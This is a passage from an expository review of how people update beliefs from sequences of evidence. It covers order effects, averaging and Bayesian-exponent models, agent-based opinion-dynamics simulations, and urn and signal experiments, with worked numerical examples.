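Here Sₖ is the belief after k items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the person's rating of item k. R is the reference point with which the person compares that rating, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. The weight depends on the anchor and on the direction of the evidence, in a pair of equations that *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* also uses:

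wₖ = αSₖ₋₁ if s(xₖ) ≤ R

wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) if s(xₖ) > R

The constants α and β represent the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. A value of 1 means full sensitivity, and 0 means the person ignores that kind of evidence. Because the weight depends on the anchor, the model has a contrast effect. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) summarizes this effect by saying that a stronger belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information.

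People can encode evidence in two ways. In evaluation mode, they rate how strongly each item supports or opposes a hypothesis, on a scale from −1 to +1, and R is 0. In estimation mode, they judge what value the item suggests, such as how likeable a person is, and R is their current belief, so an item rated 0.6 raises a belief of 0.5 but lowers a belief of 0.8.

Suppose the resident evaluates reports about the bypass with full sensitivity and starts with a belief of 0.5. A favourable report of +0.4 raises the belief by 0.5 × 0.4, to 0.7. An unfavourable report of −0.4 then lowers it by 0.7 × 0.4, to 0.42. If the unfavourable report comes first, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises by 0.7 × 0.4, to 0.58. Each report changes the belief more when it comes second, because the first report has moved the anchor in the opposite direction.

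The gap between the two orders is 0.16, which is 0.4 × 0.4. In general it equals αβ times the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief, so the model predicts more recency from stronger conflicting items. It predicts no recency when both items point the same way, because a favourable item of +0.4 always closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 1, and closing 40 per cent and then 20 per cent gives the same result as closing 20 and then 40.

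The physicians' estimates allow a rough check of the model. Among physicians who saw the history and examination first, belief rose by a third of the distance from 0.67 to 1. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell by about a third. Applying the same fractions to the second step gives a final belief of 0.51 when the laboratory results come last and 0.63 when they come first. The actual averages were 0.51 and 0.59, so the model predicts the direction of the order effect correctly but overstates its size.

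All of this assumes that people process the evidence step by step. In end-of-sequence processing, they combine the items and make one adjustment:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ[s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

The combined rating s(x₁, …, xₖ) can be a weighted average. With equal weights, reports of +0.4 and −0.4 average 0, and the resident's belief stays at 0.5. Two reports of +0.4 raise it to 0.7 in a single adjustment but to 0.82 in two separate adjustments, so agreeing reports should have more effect when they are spread out. *Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types* (Almilia, Hartono and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment by Pinsker in which people revised a share price further when consistent news came one item at a time.

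Response mode only partly determines how people process evidence. Someone who must answer after each item has to process the evidence step by step, but someone who answers only at the end may process it step by step or all at once. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to process step by step when a task is complex, because updating one belief is easier than holding several long or unfamiliar items in mind.

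| Series | Judgment after each item | Judgment only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long, simple or complex | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

A short series has at most 12 items. In a long series, attention declines as the items accumulate, which lowers α and β and creates a tendency towards primacy.

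An equally weighted average has no order effect, so the predicted primacy in short, simple series needs another assumption. Primacy arises if the first item sets the anchor and the person averages only the rest. If two reports of +0.4 are followed by two of −0.4, the first report moves the anchor to 0.7, the other three average −0.13, and the final belief is 0.61. The reverse order gives 0.39. Step-by-step processing of the same four reports gives 0.30 and 0.70, so the direction of the order effect depends on how the person processes the evidence. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes a familiar case of primacy, in which people tend to judge a person more favourably when a description begins with the good traits than when it begins with the bad ones.

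The table's predictions are easy to test for short series but less so for long ones, because in step-by-step judgment declining attention competes with the contrast effect, and the table does not show which is stronger. The model's many variables also make it hard to refute after the fact. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, which studied risky choices in a balloon-inflating task, allows that participants might have used either encoding mode and processed outcomes step by step, at the end, or by switching between the two.

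The prediction that consistent evidence produces no order effect is less secure. It held for the auditors whom Tubbs and colleagues studied. But Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found that recency depended mainly on the difference in value between two items, whether or not the items pointed the same way. This conflicts with evaluation mode, which cannot produce an order effect from two favourable items, however different their strengths. Training the participants in the task did not remove the recency.

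### Averaging

Norman Anderson's averaging model can. Anderson, a psychologist, treated a judgment as a weighted average of the values of all the items and of the person's initial opinion, s₀:

belief = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each value is a judgment on the response scale, such as how likely a report makes the claim seem, so the model averages opinions rather than likelihoods. Because the average includes the initial opinion, items that agree can still strengthen a belief. If the resident starts at 0.5 and gives equal weight to everything, one report with a value of 0.8 produces a belief of 0.65, a second such report raises it to 0.70, and a third to 0.725. Further reports with the same value would move the belief closer to 0.8 but never past it.

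People can compute the average all at once or as a running average:

new belief = old belief + w × (item value − old belief)

This has the same form as the belief-adjustment model in estimation mode. It gives surprising items more influence without an added rule for surprise. In an example from *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018), learning something else kind about a person already known to be nice changes the impression less than learning something unkind.

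Whether a running average has an order effect depends on w, the weight given to each new item. For all items to count equally, w has to shrink as they accumulate. If w stays at one half, later items count more. A resident who starts at 0.5 and hears reports with values of 0.9 and then 0.6 moves to 0.70 and then to 0.65. In the reverse order, the resident moves to 0.55 and then to 0.725. This is recency, even though both reports are favourable, and its size is w² times the difference between their values. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues found this pattern. Primacy requires w to fall faster than it would under equal weighting.

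Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, argued that people who adjust a belief towards each new piece of evidence are in effect averaging, even in tasks where Bayes' rule calls for multiplying.

The weights can also differ between people. Johar, Jedidi and Jacoby, in *A Varying-Parameter Averaging Model of On-Line Brand Evaluations*, let consumers look up facts about new brands in any order and recorded their evaluations continuously. New information counted for more among people who knew the product category or were under no time pressure. Later facts had more weight than earlier ones, but the difference was smaller among people who knew the category. These results suggest that w reflects ability as well as position, so a single recency weight for a whole population may describe few of the people in it.

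### Separate exponents for prior and evidence

The economist David Grether used a different model in 1980, one that keeps the multiplication in Bayes' rule but lets people misjudge how much each part should count. It belongs to a large literature on errors in belief updating, which Benjamin (2018) surveys in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. The model is

posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵈ × (likelihood ratio)ᶜ

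When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. A c below 1 means the person reacts too weakly to new evidence. A d below 1 means the person gives too little weight to the prior, an error known as base-rate neglect.

The two exponents affect order differently. Suppose a person starts at even odds and receives three items with likelihood ratios L₁, L₂ and L₃. The final odds are

L₁^(cd²) × L₂^(cd) × L₃^c

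Each item's likelihood ratio is raised to the power c once, but every later update raises the existing odds to the power d. A d below 1 weakens the oldest item most, which produces recency, and a d above 1 produces primacy. The exponent c applies equally to all three items, so it cannot create an order effect on its own. This agrees with Cripps's proof that raising likelihoods to a fixed power keeps a rule divisible.

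For example, suppose a person starts at even odds and receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, then one with a ratio of 1/4. If c is 1 and d is 0.8, the first report raises the odds to 4. At the next update, those odds shrink to 4^0.8 = 3.03, and the second report lowers them to 0.76, a belief of 0.43. The reverse order gives a belief of 0.57. If c is 0.5 and d is 1, the person treats the ratios as 2 and 1/2 and ends at a belief of 0.5 in either order.

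A low exponent on the prior also limits how certain someone can become. With d at one half, successive reports with a likelihood ratio of 4 each raise the belief to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.92, but never above 0.94. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) therefore predicted that recency would occur together with smaller updates when evidence agrees with the current belief. They found both effects when people guessed which box the coloured beads had come from.

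The belief in this model depends on the number of updates, not the number of days. A week without reports leaves the belief unchanged, but an uninformative report weakens it: with d at 0.8, a report with a likelihood ratio of 1 lowers a belief of 0.80 to 0.75. In the belief-adjustment model's evaluation mode, a neutral report has a rating of 0 and changes nothing. Giving people an uninformative report after a strong one is therefore a simple way to distinguish the two models. The result also depends on how reports are grouped. With the same d, two reports with ratios of 4 raise an even prior to 0.92 when they come separately, but to 0.94 if the person combines them into one update.

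Base-rate neglect is not necessarily careless. Ashinoff and colleagues considered whether people's internal record of their own prior is noisy, which would make it reasonable to discount the prior. They found some support for this in how much people's answers varied. Another explanation is that people think the world may have changed since the earlier evidence. Neither explanation applies well to a person who can still see all the evidence.

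### When favourable evidence lowers a belief

Averaging and base-rate neglect can both make a belief fall after weak support for it. Under averaging, the resident's belief fell from 0.70 to 0.65 after a mildly favourable report. In the Grether model with d at one half, a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 lowers the odds from 9 to 4.5, which lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.82. In evaluation mode with a reference point of 0, weak support never lowers a belief. But all three accounts predict that weak support raises a belief that starts at 0.5.

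Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found a case in which it did not. In their Stick Contest, a judge had to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks was more or less than five inches. One contestant was rewarded for a verdict of "longer" and the other for "shorter". Each contestant could see all the sticks and reveal one. Before acting as judges, the 723 participants said which stick they expected each contestant to show.

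About two thirds of participants expected a contestant to show the most persuasive stick available. When they saw a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in that contestant's case fell to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. This is sensible, because a contestant who shows a six-inch stick probably has nothing longer. Participants who had not expected the strongest stick stayed at 50.

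The simplest belief-adjustment model fitted these judgments worst. It did much better with a reference point above 0, which means that evidence must reach a minimum strength to count as favourable. The best-fitting model assumed that participants reasoned about the contestant's motives based on the expectations they had stated. Since participants formed their own expectations, another difference between the groups might explain part of the result. Still, the experiment suggests that order can matter through expectations, independently of weights or memory. For example, a strong report on Monday could raise the standard that the resident expects Tuesday's report to meet.

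### Stored verdicts and stored details

The formulas don't specify what a person remembers between messages. In a 1986 paper that Schlottmann discusses, Hastie and Park distinguished online from memory-based processing. In online processing, people form a judgment as information arrives and revise it each time, and may then forget the details. In memory-based processing, they store details and form a judgment only when asked. Most people cannot help forming an impression of a new acquaintance, but someone eating from a bag of mixed sweets may have no opinion on how common the lemon ones are until a friend asks.

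Online processing resembles the sequential model because each new message can change only the person's running judgment. Memory-based processing resembles the integrative model because several pieces of information are available together when the person makes the judgment. These resemblances concern the number of updates, not how the person combines the evidence, since someone who recalls three reports could either multiply their likelihoods or average them.

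Forgetting the evidence can change a memory-based verdict but not one already formed online. Suppose the resident hears a report of (0.8, 0.2) on Monday and one of (0.2, 0.8) on Wednesday. An online processor who follows Bayes' rule ends at 0.5 and keeps that verdict even after forgetting both reports. A memory-based processor uses only the reports that come to mind. If on Thursday there is a 50 per cent chance of recalling Monday's report and a 90 per cent chance of recalling Wednesday's, the average verdict from an even start is 0.38, whether the resident multiplies or averages. This recency effect arises because the later report is easier to recall, without any bias in the combination rule.

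The recency that forgetting predicts also depends on when the question is asked. If a pollster telephones a month later, when the chances of recall have fallen to 10 and 12 per cent, the average verdict is 0.49. Forgetting therefore predicts the most recency when the messages are far apart in time and the question comes soon after the last one. The contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model does not depend on time, so it predicts neither of these changes.

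Schlottmann tested whether forgetting explains recency in 80 children aged about 6 and 9. Some judged how good a child in a story had been all year from four cards in Santa's files, each showing a gold star or a black dot. Others judged how much treasure a city held. Each series appeared twice, once with a judgment after every card and once with a single judgment at the end. Recency appeared only when the children judged after every card, and it was stronger in the younger children. Forgetting the early cards should alone have produced recency both times. The children also expressed stronger beliefs when they judged only at the end. Remembering four cards for a few minutes places little demand on memory, though, so the result may not extend to reports days apart.

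Another test is whether people's verdicts match what they remember, as they should if people construct the verdict from memory but need not if they formed it earlier. Schlottmann's review of research on adults reports that recall and judgment correlate when experimenters prevent online processing, and are often unrelated otherwise. Hastie and Park thought that online processing predominates in everyday life, and that purely memory-based judgment occurs mainly when a question is unfamiliar and unexpected. On this view, a resident who knows about the coming vote would update a verdict on the bypass as new evidence arrives, while one who had never thought about it would have to form an opinion from memory when the pollster called.

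People who have formed a running judgment do not always rely on it. In Sarnoff's experiment, participants processed signals in aggregate, so their latest belief did not summarise the earlier signals as the sequential model requires. Asking for a judgment after each message therefore does not guarantee sequential processing.

### Stories and changes of perspective

The theories described so far give each item its own value or likelihood. In the story model, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed to explain jurors' decisions, the meaning of an item depends on the others. Jurors arrange testimony into an account of who did what and why, fill the gaps with general knowledge, and choose the verdict that best fits the account. A receipt for a knife might be trivial until another witness describes a quarrel. The model predicts that the same testimony will persuade more when it follows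 the order of the events than when witnesses jump between them. A recency weight cannot explain this difference, which depends on how easily the items form a story rather than on which came last. The model is less specific about how far one additional fact should move a belief.

Quantum-probability models explain order effects by changes of perspective. They use the mathematics of quantum theory without assuming anything about physics in the brain. A belief is represented by an arrow of length 1, and considering a piece of evidence means projecting the arrow onto the directions that represent that evidence. The result can depend on the order of the projections. Projecting an east-pointing arrow onto a north–south line and then onto a line running north-east leaves no length, but projecting it in the reverse order leaves half its original length. In the medical example, Trueblood and Busemeyer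 suppose that a physician cannot consider the history and the laboratory results from the same perspective, so adopting the perspective needed for one changes the belief formed from the other.

They also applied the model to an experiment in which 291 people judged fictitious criminal cases after hearing weak or strong arguments from each side, in both orders. The model fitted the answers better than two earlier models of order effects with the same number of parameters. A good fit does not show that people change perspective in this way, but the approach has also produced predictions that are easier to prove wrong. In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) proposed a model for pairs of yes-or-no questions. It predicts that the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in either order, even if the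 answers to each question change. Their tests supported this prediction.

If order effects come from separate perspectives, they should weaken once people learn to view the evidence as a whole. *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* reports a related finding, that ordinary probability described people's judgments better as they became familiar with a task.

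## Simulated populations: meeting one source at a time or many at once

An agent-based simulation applies a rule for revising opinions to a whole population. The modeller gives every agent a starting opinion, lets the agents meet news sources or one another many times, and records where their opinions settle. This can show what follows from the rule, which is hard to guess when hundreds of agents influence one another, but not whether people follow it. Many simulated populations split into opposing camps, as many real societies have, but quite different rules can produce that split. Sobkowicz (2009), in *Modelling Opinion Formation with Physics Tools*, complained that many researchers in the field focused more on their models than on the social behaviour the models were meant to explain.

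### One source heard many times

For the simulations in his 2017 draft, Sobkowicz created three groups of 1,000 agents on the scale from −1 to +1. Beliefs in the left group centred on points between −1 and −0.5, those in the middle group on points between −0.5 and 0.5, and those in the right group on points between 0.5 and 1. Each belief was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2. The source was a broader bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.4, centred on a "true" value of 0.6. In most runs, agents processed 30 per cent of their encounters with the source and ignored the rest.

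Without a filter, all three groups converged on 0.6. Agents with narrow beliefs took the longest to converge, as Bayes' rule implies. When bell curves are multiplied, each has a weight proportional to one over its squared standard deviation, so a belief with a standard deviation of 0.2 carries as much weight as four encounters with the source, and a belief with a standard deviation of 0.05 carries as much as 64 encounters.

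With a confirmation filter at full strength, beliefs narrowed to spikes in fewer than ten steps and the group averages hardly moved. This happens because the agent multiplies its belief by itself as well as by the message, so each encounter counts the belief twice and the message once. Take an agent whose belief peaks at −0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first encounter moves the peak to −0.60, the second to −0.54 and the third to −0.51, but no number of encounters can move it past −0.48, where a single unfiltered encounter would have put it. Weaker filters let more through, but even at a strength of 0.02 a sizeable gap remained between the right group and the other two.

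Imperfect memory, in which agents lose certainty between encounters, reversed much of this effect. When Sobkowicz replaced half of an agent's belief curve with one of the original width at every ignored encounter, the groups agreed on 0.6 despite the confirmation filter. With less than about a tenth replaced, the groups stayed near their starting points.

When agents filtered the source through the average belief of their own group, a small change in filter strength could change where the group ended up. The left group stayed on the left at a strength of 0.43 but moved to the centre at 0.42. In both cases the group had split after about 25 steps, with some agents near −0.5 and others, whom the source had partly persuaded, near 0. Every agent's filter was the average of both camps, so whichever camp became dominant drew in the rest. At 0.43 there were slightly too few converts, and they eventually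 went back. Even when the filter was weak enough for the left group to move, it settled near the centre, and all three groups reached 0.6 only with filters weaker than 0.1.

The figure of 0.43 applies only to this set of agents, and the jump depends on an assumption that Sobkowicz questions. Agents who hold out still count the converts as members of their group, whereas real partisans might disown them, and the group would then split instead of moving together. With imperfect memory, the jump became a smooth slope, and agents reached full agreement only when the filter was weak or when they replaced nearly all of their belief curve between the encounters they processed.

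These runs use only one source, so they cannot show how the sequential and integrative models differ. Their timescale is also uncertain. Some effects took thousands of encounters to appear, and Sobkowicz doubts whether even a few hundred are realistic if an encounter means an important speech or article.

### Pairs and meetings

Other modellers have varied how many sources an agent meets at once, usually by making the agents one another's sources. Two models dominate this work, one published by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues in 2000 and the other by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause in 2002. In both, an opinion is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, and agents move towards the average of the opinions they hear, ignoring any that differ from their own by more than a fixed amount, called the bound of confidence. Sobkowicz regards this bound as a form of confirmation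 bias.

In the Deffuant model, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step and, if their opinions are within the bound, move them closer together. In the simplest version, both agents adopt the midpoint. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, every agent hears every other agent at once and adopts the average of all opinions within the bound, including its own. Urbig and Lorenz (2004), in *Communication regimes in opinion dynamics*, showed that the two are extreme cases of a single model. They separated the communication regime, which determines who hears whom and when, from the mental model, which determines what an agent does with the opinions it hears. The simplest Deffuant model and the Hegselmann-Krause model share a mental model and differ only in the communication regime.

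Suppose the resident and the three friends rate the bypass at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and each ignores anyone more than 0.45 away. If all four meet at once, the person at 0.1 listens only to the one at 0.4 and moves to their average, 0.25. The person at 0.4 listens to those at 0.1 and 0.6 and moves to the average of all three ratings, 0.37. By symmetry, the people at 0.6 and 0.9 move to 0.63 and 0.75. If they meet in pairs instead, the result depends on who meets whom.

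| Opinion before | After one meeting of all four | After 0.1 meets 0.4 and 0.6 meets 0.9 | After 0.4 meets 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

After a second meeting of all four, the opinions are 0.42, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.58, and after a third everyone is at 0.5. If the friends instead begin with the two conversations in the third column, they form two camps 0.5 apart, which is too far for them to listen to each other, so they never agree. If the two moderates talk first, the group can still reach agreement. Each moderate can then meet one of the outer two, which leaves two people at 0.3 and two at 0.7. Two more conversations, each between someone at 0.3 and someone at 0.7, bring everyone to 0.5.

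Meetings and conversations lead to different results because of the bound of confidence, which limits agents to listening to opinions close enough to their own. At a meeting, an agent judges all the others from the opinion it arrived with, so a moderate can be influenced from both sides at once. In a series of conversations, the first changes the moderate's opinion, and therefore which agents it will listen to in the second. A confirmation filter has a similar effect, because the sequential model reapplies it after every message, while the integrative model applies it to all the messages from the same starting belief. If agents listened to everyone, however different their opinions, both the meeting and the conversations would eventually end in agreement.

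Urbig and Lorenz tested whether this holds in larger populations. They simulated 100 agents with random starting opinions and varied the number who communicated at each step from 2 to 100, with 10,000 runs for each setting. On average, opinions settled into fewer clusters when more agents communicated at once, but at some bounds between 0.28 and 0.4, groups of three or four produced more clusters than pairs did. Urbig and Lorenz did not determine the cause.

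The number of clusters is an imperfect measure, because conversations in pairs tend to leave a few agents at the extremes, who count as separate clusters. Lorenz (2007), in *Fostering Consensus in Multidimensional Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, measured the average size of the largest cluster instead. He compared "gossip" in random pairs with repeated meetings of all 200 agents, who held opinions on one to three independent issues or on how to divide a budget among two to four items. In every case, meetings produced a largest cluster of the same size with a bound on tolerated differences only about 0.8 times as large as gossip required. This consistency suggests that the advantage of meetings does not depend on one particular set-up, though all the set-ups share the same averaging rule.

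Larger meetings can also reduce the weight an agent gives its own opinion. An agent that averages over everyone in range gives its own opinion a weight of one half in a pair, but only a tenth when nine others are in range. Urbig and Lorenz could set a minimum for this weight with a parameter they call self-support. When agents met in pairs, more self-support led to fewer clusters. When all 100 agents met, it led to slightly fewer clusters if the bound was small and slightly more if the bound was large.

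They explain these opposite effects by the role of the agents in the middle. Moderates that move slowly stay in contact with both extremes for longer and can draw them together, but extreme agents that move slowly may not come within reach of the moderates in time. The effect of meeting many people at once therefore depends partly on how stubborn the agents are. In *Opinion Dynamics*, Urbig, Lorenz and Herzberg (2008) revisited both questions, also varying population size and counting major clusters separately.

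These comparisons test Sobkowicz's contrast more closely than his own runs do, but only in part. Agents average opinions both in pairs and in meetings, and each opinion is a single number that doesn't represent certainty. The simulations therefore vary how many sources an agent meets at once, but they don't show what would happen if agents multiplied likelihoods in one condition and averaged them in the other.

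### The order of conversations

In *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules* (2007), Lorenz and Urbig worked out mathematically how much timing can matter in the Deffuant model, where agents talk only in pairs. They kept the pairwise rule but replaced the random encounters with a planned schedule.

A planner can bring agents to agreement by lining them up by opinion and having the first talk to the second, the second to the third, and so on down the line, then starting again. If agents meet halfway, this "phone chain" produces agreement whenever the bound of confidence is at least twice the largest gap between neighbouring opinions. Among 1,000 randomly spread opinions, the largest gap is usually less than 0.01, so a bound of 0.02 is normally enough. When pairs meet at random instead, agreement is nearly certain only if the bound exceeds about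 0.3.

To prevent agreement, the planner can let the lower half of the population talk only among themselves until they settle near 0.25, while the upper half settle near 0.75. With a bound below 0.5, the two halves can then never influence each other, even if the planner later lets everyone talk. Lorenz and Urbig proved that 0.5 is the limit for very large populations with evenly spread opinions. For bounds between roughly 0.02 and 0.5, the schedule alone can therefore determine whether 1,000 agents agree.

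Both schedules require someone who knows every agent's opinion, and random encounters are very unlikely to reproduce the phone chain in a large population. Lorenz and Urbig also simulated agents who seek out their own conversation partners. "Balancing" agents look for someone with a lower opinion than their own after talking to someone with a higher one. This made consensus more likely, particularly when agents adjusted their opinions cautiously. "Curious" agents, who keep looking in the same direction, made consensus more likely only if they were not cautious.

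### Confirmation bias and order

Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, modeled a single persuaded agent that has confirmation bias and shows recency. The usual argument is that the bias leads to primacy, since the first message shapes the belief through which a person judges the second. They required that a message have no effect if it is identical to the agent's opinion or has no overlap with it. The agent first averages its belief with the message, then pulls the result back towards its original belief by raising each of the two to a power and multiplying them, with exponents that sum to 1.

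Suppose both stages use equal weights, and an undecided agent hears first from someone certain that a claim is true and then from someone certain that it is false. The average of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, and the pull towards the agent's earlier belief reduces this to 0.63. The second message lowers the average to 0.32, which the pull raises to 0.47. The agent ends slightly closer to the second speaker, and the reverse order gives 0.53.

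Allahverdyan and Galstyan conclude that confirmation bias need not lead to primacy, and the example is consistent with this. It is less clear that the bias causes the recency. A plain running average that also moved the agent to 0.63 after the first message would end at 0.46 after the second. Averaging with a constant weight therefore produces slightly more recency on its own than the full rule, in which the pull towards the original belief reduces the effect. Their rule yields primacy only at settings where a message moves the agent away from the message's own position.

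Nishi and Masuda obtained the opposite result with agents that combine evidence by multiplication. In *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias*, an agent receives a signal favouring one of two opinions from one randomly chosen peer at a time, and updates by Bayes' rule. Before updating, an agent that already leans one way misreads a contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q. The first signal permanently fixes the agent's opinion when q is 1, and a few early signals usually do so when q is large but less than 1.

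This primacy can divide a population that starts out undecided. Nishi and Masuda calculated that two agents can disagree once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the probability that a signal matches its sender's opinion. If θ is 75 per cent, the threshold is one third. With 100 agents, every run ended in agreement only when q was close to zero.

Given both models, an experimenter who observes recency cannot rule out confirmation bias. The direction of the order effect depends on whether people distort a message and then multiply it by their existing belief, or average it with that belief.

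People might also judge each message as it arrives but combine all of them later. Moussaïd (2013), in *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception*, simulated agents of this kind. Each news item has a danger level D between 0 (reassuring) and 1 (alarming), and a safety level of 1 − D. When an item arrives, the agent compares D with its current perception of the risk, r. It gives the item a weight of 1 if the two differ by less than 0.2, a weight of 0 if they differ by more than 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 otherwise. The agent stores the item with its weight and recalculates r from everything in memory:

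r = 1 − exp[−0.8 × danger / (safety + 0.2)]

Here "danger" and "safety" are the weighted totals over all stored items. The formula combines the items together and does not depend on their order, but each item's weight depends on what the agent believed when that item arrived. An agent that knows nothing starts at r = 0. If it first receives a balanced item with D = 0.5, r rises to 0.36, and an alarming item with D = 0.9 then raises it to 0.67. If the alarming item comes first, the agent dismisses it as too far from its current view, and r is only 0.36 after the balanced item. Combining the evidence in a single calculation therefore does not remove order effects if people have already weighted each item as it arrived.

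Moussaïd placed 2,500 such agents on a grid and gave them access to 101 items, spread evenly from reassuring to alarming. Agents could search for items themselves or exchange them with neighbours, and they passed on the items to which they gave the most weight. When they talked often and searched little, uniformly worried or uniformly calm neighbourhoods formed, although everyone had access to the same items. When they searched often, they learned most of the items, and nearly all agents settled near 0.5. In these runs, agents disagreed because they knew only part of the evidence and had received it from neighbours who had already selected it.

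## Experiments with known probabilities

When someone hears an engineer's doubts about a planned bypass, no one can say exactly how far their opinion should shift. Experimenters therefore use artificial evidence, so that they can compare participants' judgements with a correct answer. In the classic task, two urns contain different mixtures of coloured balls. The experimenter picks one urn at random, draws balls from it and asks participants how likely it is that the balls came from a particular urn. Participants know the mixtures and the chance of picking each urn, so Bayes' rule gives the correct probability after every draw. In another version, participants judge whether a project is a success or a failure from signals of known accuracy. A signal that is 80 per cent accurate points to the true state 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is a success or a failure.

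### Two signals that conflict

Agranov and Reshidi ran the project task online with 1,202 people in the United States, in 12 groups of about 100. Each person completed 20 rounds and learned the true state after each one. In most groups, success and failure were equally likely at the start, and participants received two independent signals, one more accurate than the other. The main analysis covers the cases where the signals disagreed, because when they agree, the correct belief is so close to 0 or 100 per cent that nearly all mistakes must go in one direction.

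In the easier task, a signal that was 85 per cent accurate pointed to failure, and one that was 80 per cent accurate pointed to success. The odds of success are therefore 0.80/0.20 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.71, a probability of 41.4 per cent. In the harder task, the signals were 95 and 85 per cent accurate, and the correct answer is 23.0 per cent.

Some participants saw both signals at once, and others saw them in one of two orders. Instead of the stronger signal, participants in another group were told a prior at the start, that 85 per cent of projects fail (95 per cent in the harder task), and then saw only the weaker signal. The correct answer was the same in every group.

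| Average belief in success (per cent) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41.4 | 23.0 |
| Both signals together | 41.7 | 33.4 |
| Stronger signal first, weaker last | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Weaker signal first, stronger last | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| Stated prior, then weaker signal | 63.8 | 61.9 |

Reversing the order of the signals changed the average answer by 29 points in the easier task and 39 points in the harder one, and the last signal always had more influence. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the second signal followed immediately after the first answer and the first signal stayed on the screen. These participants could therefore see both signals when they gave their final answer, just as the simultaneous groups could. Being able to compare two sources does not seem to remove the recency effect if the person has already judged one of them.

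Response mode, rather than format, could explain the result, because the sequential groups stated a belief after each signal and the simultaneous groups stated only one. The group with the stated prior gave no answer before the signal arrived, yet its final beliefs were about the same as those of people who saw the stronger signal first. An intermediate answer therefore doesn't seem necessary for the error, although a stated prior could cause a similar error for a different reason.

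Participants also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. In a 2024 version of the paper, Agranov and Reshidi plotted each participant's average answers. Many participants clustered around the belief that the last signal alone would justify when the signals were sequential, but few did when they were simultaneous. An average of 60.9 per cent would result, for example, if half the participants answered 80 per cent, based on the last signal alone, and the other half gave the correct answer.

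### Why the best format depended on the task

Participants had little trouble with a single signal. After the first signal, the median answer was exactly right in all four sequential groups, and about three quarters of the people who should have answered 5 per cent did so. They had difficulty combining two signals of different accuracy.

Agranov and Reshidi attribute the errors to the shape of Bayes' rule. Suppose two signals conflict and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. If the signals are 85 and 80 per cent accurate, the less accurate one has a 41.4 per cent chance of being right. If they are 97 and 92 per cent accurate, that chance falls to 26.2 per cent, although the accuracies are still five points apart. The chance is lower in the second case because an error rate of 3 per cent is less than half of 8 per cent, while 15 per cent is three-quarters of 20 per cent. Someone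 who looks only at the five-point difference will treat the two cases alike.

Such a person might subtract the difference from 50, which gives 45 per cent in the easier task and 40 per cent in the harder one. Across six pairs of accuracies, the best-fitting mixture gave this linear rule a weight of 58 per cent and Bayes' rule a weight of 42 per cent. The mixture predicts answers of 43 and 33 per cent, close to the actual averages for simultaneous signals. Feedback slowly raised the weight on Bayes' rule, which reached 56 per cent by the last five rounds.

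Another explanation is that people who are unsure of their reasoning cautiously answer closer to 50 per cent. Enke and Graeber had found this pattern in an earlier experiment that also measured how sure people were of their answers. When Agranov and Reshidi reanalysed those data, the accuracies and the difference between them still predicted the size of the errors after they allowed for uncertainty, so people can evidently make errors even when they are confident.

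In the easier task, people weighed simultaneous signals almost perfectly on average, so presenting the signals in sequence could only make their answers less accurate. In the harder task, they gave the stronger signal too little weight when both arrived together. Presenting the stronger signal last added an opposite error that offset the first, and the average answer of 25.0 per cent was not significantly different from the correct one.

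This is of limited use, because whoever arranges the signals must know which one is more accurate and roughly how much people will underrate it. In the easier task, the same order made the average answer about 10 points too low. The correction also applies to the average answer, not to each person's. Many participants in the harder task answered close to 5 per cent, following the last signal alone, so others must have answered well above 23 per cent.

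The results for simultaneous signals cannot rule out Sobkowicz's integrative formula, because the formula allows unequal weights. Any answer between the beliefs that two conflicting signals would separately justify is a weighted average of those beliefs. With equal weights, averaging the normalised likelihoods gives 47.5 per cent in the easier task and 45 per cent in the harder one, and both figures are too high. Giving the stronger signal 59 per cent of the weight in the easier task and 65 per cent in the harder one reproduces the observed averages exactly.

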